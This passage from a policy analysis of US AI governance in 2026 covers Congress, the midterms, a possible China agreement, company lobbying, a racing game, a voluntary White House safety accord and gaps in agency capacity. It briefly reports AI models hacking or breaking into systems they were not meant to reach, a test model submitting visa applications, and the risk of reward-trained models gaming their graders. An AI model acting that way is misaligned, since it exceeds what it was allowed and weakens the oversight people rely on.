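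On November 19, after the midterm elections, Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption," under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. That would please the states but remove much of what the companies hoped to gain. The bill had not become law by late November, and it will expire when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first.

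### The warnings of September 2026

On September 12 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for more government oversight. Trump dismissed the effort two days later as a "conspiracy." House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to him, according to the Associated Press's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Senate Majority Leader John Thune was more receptive. He spoke that same night with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, about a bill they were working on, and said Congress could address the most serious threats without losing the race with China.

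Other Republicans acted on their own. Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, and John Kennedy planned to propose requiring that developers be able to shut down their systems. Senator Rick Scott doubted that much would come of it, since Congress couldn't pass a budget. As of September 28, the only AI measure that Congress might plausibly pass before the elections concerned electricity costs, and News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) called it "relatively toothless."

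Congress has moved quickly before. A Republican president and congressional Democrats worked together to rescue the financial system in 2008 and the economy in 2020, the Associated Press notes. In both cases the damage was already visible. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. A warning from company executives gives legislators much less reason to take a political risk, especially when their own president calls it a conspiracy.

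### The midterms and public opinion

Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027, when they will chair the committees and control most subpoenas. They could demand the review framework that the administration has refused to publish, although a president can resist a subpoena in court for months or years. Senator Ruben Gallego's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee* proposes a special committee on AI for the new Congress.

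The election did much less to help Democrats pass laws. Any AI bill will have to survive a veto from a president who wants light regulation, as Londoño (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Londoño, who also favors light regulation, sees this as a chance for a modest compromise. Democrats could also attach AI provisions to a spending bill, since a veto would risk a partial government shutdown, but they would share the blame for one. Trump now needs Democratic support for broad preemption of state AI laws, which Democrats have been more protective of than Republicans.

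Polls suggest that most voters would support stricter AI rules. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought development was too slow. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

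There is little evidence that these worries decide votes. Someone can fear AI and still vote on prices or health care, and a poll about AI alone doesn't show which matters more to them. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue in the midterm campaign, so the result is a poor measure of what voters want done about it. Investors seem to have cared more about who won than why, since technology stocks lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election.

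Public opinion can still affect politicians who expect AI to matter more in the next election. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia made AI part of his reelection campaign, and Obama has urged Democrats considering a run for president to prepare a clear plan for it. So far, Trump has put more pressure on Republican politicians than voters have.

### What an agreement with China would need

Plan A, the deal with China that *AI 2040* recommends, would begin in 2029 and would have to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. Whether it could survive them depends partly on its legal form.

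A president's successor could drop an executive agreement as easily as the president signed it. Obama concluded the Iran nuclear deal in 2015 without asking the Senate to approve it as a treaty, and Trump abandoned it in 2018. A 1961 arms control law may also block an executive agreement on AI. It forbids the executive to commit the country to militarily significant limits on its armaments without a treaty or an act of Congress, and lawyers would argue over whether an AI model is an armament.

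A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which in practice requires support from both parties. An easier route is for both chambers to approve an agreement by ordinary legislation. The North American Free Trade Agreement passed the Senate that way in 1993 with 61 votes, too few for a treaty.

Senate consent makes an agreement harder to reach but doesn't make it permanent. In 2002, George W. Bush withdrew from a missile defense treaty without asking the Senate, which had approved it 30 years earlier. Informal limits can last for a while if both sides find them useful. The United States and the Soviet Union largely observed a 1979 treaty on nuclear missiles until 1986, although the Senate never approved it.

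For Plan A, domestic legislation might matter more than the treaty. The government would need legal authority to stop American companies from training models and to let Chinese inspectors into their data centers. Many treaties don't bind private companies until Congress passes a law to carry them out. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress took another 18 months to pass the law that let international inspectors into American chemical plants. That law requires officials to get a warrant if a plant's owner refuses entry.

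A statute like that would outlast the president who signed it. A successor could leave the agreement with China and enforce the law halfheartedly, but the limits on training would remain law until Congress repealed them, which would be hard for the same reasons that such a law is so hard to pass.

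## How far can competing AI companies shape or defeat a president's policy?

AI companies could obstruct a law that limited AI training. They have the money to fight it, and Congress would need their help to write it because they know the technology best. A president who acts without Congress also depends on them. But the companies compete with one another and often want opposite things, so a president has some choice about which ones to listen to.

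### Where their leverage comes from

Developers know far more about their models than the government does. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a September 29, 2026 *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An official who relied on OpenAI's own account during those months might never have heard of the warnings.

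Lawmakers have the same problem when they decide which models a rule should cover. The draft Great American AI Act used a threshold of 10^26 computing operations. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of the computing power used had typically been too high. The draft's sponsors therefore chose a threshold without being able to know which models it would cover.

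Agencies also depend on the companies' products. When Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's Claude, he had to give agencies that relied on it six months to switch. On September 29 he unveiled America.gov, an AI chatbot that helps people find government services and may soon handle passport applications. The more such services the government runs, the more disruption it risks by acting suddenly against a supplier. Competition limits this leverage, though, because the government needs the industry more than it needs any one company. OpenAI signed its Pentagon contract within a day of the move against Anthropic.

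Companies and their investors also spend heavily on politics. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million that opposes strict AI rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's frontier AI law and was running for Congress. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports Trump. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favor AI safeguards.

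Access to the president may matter more than donations. In April 2025 the administration began requiring a license to sell Nvidia's H20 AI chip to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump that July, and within days the company announced that the government would grant the licenses. Few people affected by a federal rule get to argue with the president in person, though the timing doesn't prove that Huang changed Trump's mind.

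A company that wants to avoid regulation can also argue that restraint would help a rival. David Sacks used this argument when he persuaded Trump to call off the signing of the AI order in May 2026. China's state broadcaster CGTN (2026), citing Politico and other outlets, reported that his call blindsided White House staff, who had thought he supported the order. The argument is hard for a president to dismiss because it is sometimes true. To check it, the president would need to know how close the rivals are, and the companies hold much of that information.

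### A race between two companies

A simple game shows why a company might sincerely ask for a rule and still refuse to slow down without one. Two equally matched companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. They share a market worth 8 points. At the same pace they get 4 points each, but if only one races, it gets 7 and the other gets 1. Racing also risks an accident that would bring lawsuits and public anger on the whole industry. That risk costs each company 2 points if one of them races, 3 points if both do, and nothing if both slow down. (The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for the basic result.)

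| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −1, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets −1 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 5 points by racing and 4 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 point by racing and −1 by slowing. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B, so both race and get 1 point each when they could have had 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies would support a rule that made them both slow down, even though neither would slow down alone.

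A president could change the result by fining companies that race. The effect depends on the expected fine, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the expected fine is above 2 points, each company does better by slowing down whatever the other does. If it is between 1 and 2 points, a company will slow down only if it expects the other to do the same, so a rule that could have worked will fail if neither company expects the other to comply. If inspectors catch one violation in four, the fine has to exceed 8 points, the value of the entire market, to bring the expected fine above 2. By that standard, the $10,000 maximum fine in the Defense Production Act is far too small to deter racing.

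If the rule binds A but not B, because B has won an exemption or is outside US jurisdiction, A gets −1 and B gets 5. Each company still loses 2 points to the danger instead of 3, and B takes most of the market. A now has good reason to fight a rule that it would have supported if the rule had covered everyone. This assumes that the two companies start at the same level. If B is a year behind, A can slow down for a while without losing its customers, and the president has that long to bring B under the rule.

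The companies' choices also depend on how dangerous they think racing is. Suppose both expect the danger to make each of them lose 6 points if one races and 8 if both do. A company would then get 1 point from racing alone and 4 if both slowed down. Each will slow down if it is sure the other will, so they need a way to check on each other more than they need a fine. But if B still thinks the danger is small, B will race. A will then race too, because it expects −4 from racing and −5 from slowing down alone.

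The real companies disagree in a similar way. According to *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for leading developers to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk wanted safety measures to catch up, while Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg played down the danger. Zuckerberg's doubts could be enough to undo a voluntary slowdown because Meta builds competing models, whereas Huang's company mostly sells chips to the others.

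The game exaggerates how reluctant companies are to hold back. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and Altman said the next day that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model," the Associated Press reported. A company may hold back a model on its own if it fears embarrassment or expects a short delay, but it would find it much harder to give up its place in the market for a year.

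### The September 29 accord

Trump had refused to back a coordinated slowdown, but two weeks later he invited the companies to lunch. That morning he promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. After the lunch he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk (for xAI), Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also came to the lunch but did not sign.

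Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the "four layers" of control that each company promised to set up:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
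- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The recent concern about break-ins came from tests that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed, in which their models got into systems they were not supposed to reach. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards.

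The four layers do not limit how fast a company may develop AI or how capable its models may become, and they do not require anyone to report to the government. The highest authority is a committee of the company's own board, which is a weaker check at a company like Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes. The Associated Press noted that the companies were already doing some of what the layers call for or had promised to. In 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made President Biden a similar promise of internal and external testing.

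The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise." According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. A broken promise could still have some legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a false public statement about a product as deception, and shareholders can sue over one that misled them. But a regulator would have trouble proving that a company had failed to maintain "robust" controls, because the accord doesn't define the word.

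The executive order that Trump signed the same day did even less to restrain the companies. It told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump also asked Congress to put the new term into law. If Congress agreed, a later law to limit AI that far surpasses people would need another name for it.

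*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. His remarks two weeks earlier suggest why. According to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026), he said that companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse," though he didn't explain what he thought they wanted. He also wanted to stay ahead of China, and thought that rules would last only if Congress and the White House agreed on them. An accord suits these last two concerns, since it doesn't slow companies down and needs no vote. It does little about his suspicion of the companies' motives, because it lets them police themselves.

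Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start." Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) found investors and startup founders "ebullient" about the hands-off approach at a San Francisco technology event in October. The accord leaves the game's payoffs almost unchanged. Outside audits could eventually help companies trust one another, but only if the companies shared the results and had agreed on a limit for the auditors to check.

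### The limits that companies have asked for

Some of the companies wanted more than this. OpenAI set out the limits it favored in a policy blueprint in June 2026, the month it agreed to delay GPT-5.6. In July, about 1,300 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement asking the US government to help them pace AI progress. The statement doesn't commit their employers, but it makes it harder for a company to tell a president that nobody who understands the technology wants limits.

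In November OpenAI's leaders proposed limits that AI companies would agree on among themselves. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a shared way to measure them (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On November 30 Altman and Brockman called for evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before going past each limit. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

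AI companies may not be able to hold back their products together without the government, because competitors who agree to do so risk breaking antitrust law unless the president approves the agreement under the Defense Production Act. Persuading every developer to join would be another obstacle. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will find it difficult to get all the frontier developers to agree.

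Any such agreement also needs a metric. Pachocki chose perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. A tester gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigned to each token that came next. The perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. If a model gives the correct token a probability of one quarter every time, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

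Perplexity is useful for this purpose because it is a single number that a tester can calculate with little effort, on a text that the developer has never seen, without asking the model to do anything dangerous. It can also rank models that are all better than people at predicting text. But it doesn't show how far ahead of people they are in any sense that matters to a government. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people did worse at this task than even small models of the time, which nobody thought were superintelligent.

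Kaplan raised other objections on December 4. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A company could use that method to make a model much better at hacking or research while barely changing how well it predicts ordinary text, so the model would stay within the limit. More reinforcement learning could also make models less safe, since a model trained for rewards may learn to satisfy whoever grades it instead of doing what its developers intended.

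Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so Kaplan had a commercial reason to resist a measure that OpenAI had chosen. But he also published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, which he didn't need to do if he only wanted to block the idea. His objections seem right, but they count more against using perplexity alone than against using it at all, because a combination of tests would be harder to game. A combination would also give the companies more to argue about, because each added test could favor one developer over another.

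### An invitation to steer, or an attempt to write the terms?

These requests could mean that the companies want a president to do what they cannot do alone. The game shows that such a request can be rational. Making his request has hurt Amodei politically, and Basu describes him as a "MAGA bogeyman." A company interested only in good relations with Trump would have kept quiet about slowing down.

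But the companies may also want to write the rules before somebody else does. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy when large ones met officials in August about the government's framework for reviewing models. Rules that cost money to follow can still help big companies, which can afford auditors that a startup can't. Brockman helped to fund a campaign against strict AI rules and later co-wrote a proposal to cap AI capabilities. These positions are consistent if he wants companies, rather than legislators, to control the limits.

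Companies' warnings about danger are weak evidence of sincere concern. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," while laying out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Companies selling shares have to disclose serious risks, so the warning would probably have been there whether or not executives were worried. Requests for regulation are also weak evidence when the president has already said no, because a company can make them with little fear that he will agree.

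So far the second reading describes the results better. The only agreement that the companies and the president have signed covers things the companies were largely doing already, and leaves them to develop the standards. The first reading hasn't been properly tested, since no president has offered the companies a binding limit that applied to all of them. A president could do so by adding inspectors and penalties to the Altman-Brockman proposal and asking Congress to pass it. OpenAI would find it awkward to oppose its own idea, and a company that praised the voluntary version but fought the binding one would show that it didn't want to be bound.

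Companies that wanted Trump to do less mostly succeeded, at least in public. The review period shrank from 90 days to 30, and the accord contained no penalties. Companies that wanted him to do more got very little. But Trump already disliked regulation before companies lobbied him, so we can't tell from these cases how well the same pressure would work on a president who wanted to slow AI down. That president would have allies inside the industry, and could use Anthropic's support to answer Meta's objections.

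### Models that anyone can download

Openly released models weaken both the president and the companies. When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models in June, Anthropic could withdraw them because they ran on computers under its control. Once a developer has published a model's weights, people may have copied them onto thousands of machines, and no order to the developer will remove those copies. The government's August framework does not cover such models.

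The best open models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading American models. If a president delays a closed model because it is good at hacking, the delay can keep that ability out of general circulation for about that long. An agreement among American companies to slow down would face the same limit. In the game, releasing an open model is equivalent to an irreversible choice to race.

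Open models also let the government bypass its suppliers. An agency that runs a downloaded model on its own computers doesn't have to accept a developer's terms, and the developer can't cut off its access. The Pentagon could retrain such a model to remove restrictions without arguing over what the Defense Production Act allows. But it would have to accept a weaker model, and might have to choose between an American one and a better one from China.

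## Can the bureaucracy carry out a president's decision?

Even with willing companies and a clear law, a president needs officials who can carry out a decision. A government's ability to carry out a particular task is called state capacity, and it depends on staff, knowledge, money and legal authority. A government that has the capacity for one task may still lack it for another. The US government pays Social Security benefits to about 70 million people every month, but it has never had to decide whether a company may train an AI model.

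### From the president's desk to a data center

Suppose a president decides that labs must get approval before training any model above a set capability. The aim is to stop companies from building, without permission, an AI that could replace their own best researchers. Congress has passed a law that allows this, so the executive branch now has to carry out the decision.

Someone has to choose an agency, and none fits well. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, can evaluate models but can't order a company to do anything. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs export controls, issues licenses and punishes violators, but it mostly deals with goods and technology going abroad. The NSA knows a great deal about computer security, but it is a spy agency, and many in Congress would object to its inspecting American companies. If the president has CAISI do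 the testing and the export bureau issue the licenses, two offices have to agree before a company gets an answer.

Lawyers then have to write the rule, and "train a model" is vague. A company could train a modest model and improve it in a hundred small steps, or leave the model unchanged and give it better tools and more computing time per task. CAISI will get more applications than it can handle if the rule covers every such change, but companies will do more of the work after the first large training run if the rule covers only that run. An agency normally has to publish a draft rule, take comments and answer the serious ones, which often takes a year or more. It can skip these steps in an emergency, but a court may later decide that there was no emergency.

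The test is harder still because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Officials could use computing power as a stand-in for capability, but Kaplan's figures show that this can be badly wrong. They could extrapolate from smaller models, though some abilities improve suddenly. Or they could let the company start training and require it to pause at intervals for testing. That is probably the best option, but it changes the president's order, which was meant to make companies get approval before training. A company would instead ask for approval after it had spent, say, $500 million, when an official will find it much harder to refuse.

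Someone also has to write the test. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry. (CAISSI is CAISI's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) Scale AI, which built DualChem, sells data and testing to AI developers, and Meta bought 49% of it in 2025. Under a licensing law, a company nearly half owned by one applicant would be helping to write the test for all of them, though that doesn't make DualChem biased.

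Servers training a model look the same as servers answering customers' questions, so an inspector needs job records, power readings and enough expertise to notice what is missing from them. Private companies own almost 94% of the computing power in the United States, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Developers often rent their servers from a cloud company, so the inspector may have to deal with two firms. If the owner refuses entry, the inspector will generally need a warrant.

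A company that fails the test will appeal, first inside the Commerce Department and then in court. The judge will want written reasons, which are awkward to provide if the test was classified. Or its chief executive may skip the formal appeal and see the president, as Nvidia's did over chip sales to China.

Finally, the government needs a penalty. Export-control law allows up to 20 years in prison for willful violations and civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction. But an unapproved training run involves no transaction, so Congress would have to base the fine on something else, such as the company's revenue. Officials would also have to be willing to punish a company whose models other agencies use every day.

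The clause that says what happens when CAISI doesn't answer an application could matter more than any of this, because it could change the rule's effect without anyone disobeying the president. If the company has to wait for an answer, a backlog turns the rule into a ban. This could easily happen, since the export bureau's backlog of license applications in the summer of 2025 was reportedly its longest in more than 30 years. If the law instead treats 30 days of silence as approval, the same backlog turns the rule into a requirement to fill in a form.

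### Why orders change on the way down

Economists call one source of these difficulties the principal-agent problem. A principal gives a task to an agent who knows more about it and may want something else. A homeowner who hires a builder has this problem, because the builder knows whether the roof needs replacing and earns more by replacing it.

The training rule creates a chain of such relationships. The president relies on the commerce secretary, who relies on CAISI's testers, who rely on the company's engineers to explain what the model can do. The secretary may also want to promote American AI exports. A tester may hope to work for the company, and the engineers want to finish their training run. The message can change even if nobody lies. For example, a tester reports that a model is "close to the ceiling on two tests," a manager summarizes this as "below the ceiling," and the president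 hears that it is safe.

Small risks of failure at each stage add up. The order above needed an agency, a legal text, a test, inspectors, an appeals process and penalties. If each has a 90% chance of working as the president intended, and the chances are independent, all six work only 53% of the time. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky made this kind of calculation famous in *Implementation* (1973), a study of a federal jobs program in Oakland that produced few jobs. If officials can try each stage a second time, at the same odds, the chance that all six work rises to 94%. But second attempts take time, and a company may finish its training run in the meantime.

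Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that even full power to fire agency heads would not be enough to make the executive branch do what the president wants, because officials settle most questions at the lowest level they can, and only the most important or difficult ones reach the president. He guessed that about 99% of the branch's work, by volume, consists of individual decisions, such as whether a person qualifies for a benefit. Approving the training of a model would be another such decision, and a president can fire the commerce secretary over a bad approval only after hearing about it.

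Firing people can also leave nobody to do the work. In April 2026 the administration hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, without giving a reason (Collins 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

Loyal officials have a different problem when they can't tell what the president wants. Rozenshtein called Trump's preferences "unstable." Goldsmith cited a US attack on a boat near Venezuela in September 2025, in which a military commander carried out a second strike that Trump later said he wouldn't have wanted. This happened in the armed forces, which have a stricter chain of command than any civilian agency. An official at CAISI who had watched Trump cancel an AI order in May and sign a similar one in June would have even less guidance than that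 commander.

### What the agencies have to work with

Egan and her co-authors argue that the government needs three capacities to manage AI risks. Situational awareness means noticing and understanding new capabilities and dangers. Policy agility means changing the rules quickly when the evidence changes. Incident response means containing the damage when something goes wrong. They wrote in November 2025, before the events of 2026 tested all three capacities.

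Situational awareness depends heavily on CAISI, which gets $10 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts this at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, including benefits and overhead, $10 million pays for 33 specialists and leaves nothing for computing power. The draft Great American AI Act would have authorized ten times as much.

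CAISI does have access to some important models. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in 2024 that let it test their models before release, and by October 2026 the Commerce Department had used its voluntary reviews on leading models from those two companies and Google, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). But outsiders can no longer judge how good the tests are, because CAISI has stopped publishing its reports. Congress began asking why in August. ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crashes the cars itself, publishes the data and sets national standards. AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from firms they have chosen, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026).

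The export bureau is bigger. Congress gave it about $235 million for 2026, but that money has to cover controls on everything from machine tools to chips. As recently as 2024, it had one officer checking exports across Southeast Asia, a major route for smuggled AI chips. To oversee domestic training runs as well, it would have to hire more people or move staff from work that already needs them.

The intelligence agencies have far more money than CAISI. The administration asked Congress for $81.9 billion for national intelligence in 2026, more than 8,000 times CAISI's budget. The agencies don't publish how much they spend on understanding AI or how many people work on it. They are also losing staff. In August 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates them, announced plans to cut its staff by more than 40%. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government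 capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that any collective action on AI has to include rebuilding the government's expertise, starting now.

To make policy more agile, Egan and colleagues recommend that officials write plans for particular scenarios before a crisis, including a plan to make testing and information-sharing mandatory if companies stop volunteering. The government had no such plan when Anthropic announced Mythos, so it spent months writing a voluntary procedure and meanwhile fell back on export controls. Agility also depends on a stable institution. An office that exists only because a commerce secretary wants it can lose its role or its name when the secretary's priorities change. In June a House committee approved a bill to write CAISI into law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*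 (2026).

Incident response has depended mainly on companies' willingness to report what went wrong. Egan and colleagues want the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, to update its response plans with AI companies and rehearse them regularly. They also want each serious incident investigated afterwards, as plane crashes are. But the agency lost about a third of its staff in 2025. If a company's AI agents break out of a test next month, its engineers will probably be the first to know and the best able to stop them.

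### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, that might avoid some of these weaknesses. It is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

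The White House AI task force is supposed to coordinate federal work on AI, keep the United States ahead and protect Americans' interests. Another of its aims is in the title of AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). The group also has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that this period began when the group adopted its charter on October 15, so the report is due by February 12, 2027.

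At that first meeting, the members asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological and other dual-use risks, and control of AI models. They did not discuss new laws or rules. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how they divided the work. Michael will build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the September accord. The group's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned AI companies that slow reporting "will not be tolerated," but did not say what would happen to a company that reported slowly.

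The main progress so far is a set of deadlines, which the September accord lacked. In early December the six companies that signed the accord agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor on December 31, even if the audit produced no findings for a year.

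Kupor and other officials think securities law rivals government oversight and will give force to audits and reports to company boards. They may be right that directors will take a written warning seriously. But securities law mainly protects investors from being misled. If a company tells its shareholders that it is taking a dangerous gamble and then takes it, it hasn't misled them, but everyone else still bears the risk.

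A small group near the president does shorten the chain between him and the people who carry out his decisions. Clayton can take a dispute between the Pentagon and the Commerce Department to Wiles the same day, and a company knows that the people calling speak for the president. Egan and colleagues had recommended something similar, a working group on AI and national security led by two White House offices.

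But the members have the same disagreements as the rest of the administration. According to Curi, Bessent and Wiles have encouraged some oversight, while Michael is wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition. Kupor told her there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else," but he was referring to the goal of winning, and people who share that goal can still disagree about whether to delay a particular model. Michael, who is building the early-warning system, is among the officials most worried about slowing companies down. He may still build a good one, since the Pentagon wants to know about hacks as much as anyone does.

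The group also has no power over companies beyond what its members already have in their other jobs, which take up most of their time. For the training rule, it could choose the agency and settle arguments over the text in a week, but it would still need CAISI to run the tests and someone to visit the data centers.

Several officials now oversee CAISI. It belongs to the Commerce Department, and its acting director also runs its parent institute. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, says that in October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. It adds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the plan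 to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

The move could ease one principal-agent problem, since a tester's warning would pass through fewer people before reaching the president. But it may create another, because a tester who works near the president's advisers will know which findings they would rather not hear. Critics told ABC News that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others think the move could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. So far the Super Intelligence Force seems to add a layer rather than replace the old ones, because the agencies under it still do the testing and hold the legal powers. It could become more useful if its February report led to a single office with a budget and clear authority, but Kupor has suggested that the group may instead divide AI regulation among several agencies.

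### What friction prevents

Slow officials can also save a president from a mistake. Goldsmith pointed out that when agencies argue over a proposal, they often raise facts the president didn't know. Someone reviewing the training rule might notice that its biology test would also block a drug company's model for designing vaccines. A president who sent the order straight to the data centers wouldn't learn this until the drug company complained. Rozenshtein replied that nobody knows how much of this deliberation the government needs.

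The case for friction is stronger when orders are unlawful. In 1972 Richard Nixon's White House gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the tax agency, a list of political opponents to investigate. Walters took it to the treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked the list in his safe. In a milder example from 2026, the formal documents against Anthropic were much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. That reduced the damage but did not prevent it, since a judge still found that the government had acted illegally.

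Bureaucratic friction can delay good orders as well as bad ones, though. An official who can quietly avoid acting on a list of enemies can also avoid acting on an order to stop a dangerous training run. Delay is more useful when a lawyer has to approve an order, or a tester has to write down reasons for refusing a license, because somebody then has a chance to catch an error or an abuse. A three-month wait because CAISI can't afford another engineer provides no such check. A president could shorten that wait by hiring the engineer, while keeping the legal review. The extra engineer would also make a vindictive refusal quicker to carry out, which is a good reason to insist on written reasons that a court can read.

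## Is there enough time for a government to decide and act?

A government responds in stages, and hiring another engineer shortens only one of them. Officials first have to notice that something has changed and believe it. Enough people with power then have to agree on what to do, and a leader has to sign an order or a legislature has to pass a law to authorize it. An agency then has to implement the decision, which has an effect only once companies behave differently and the danger shrinks. These stages can overlap, but a delay in one usually delays the result.

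Recognizing a problem can take a government longer than deciding and acting combined. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and killed 189 people, American regulators let the model keep flying. After a second crash killed 157 people on March 10, 2019, they grounded it within three days. The regulators already had the legal power to ground it, and airlines obeyed at once, so working out that the plane itself might be at fault took up nearly all of the four and a half months between the first crash and the grounding.

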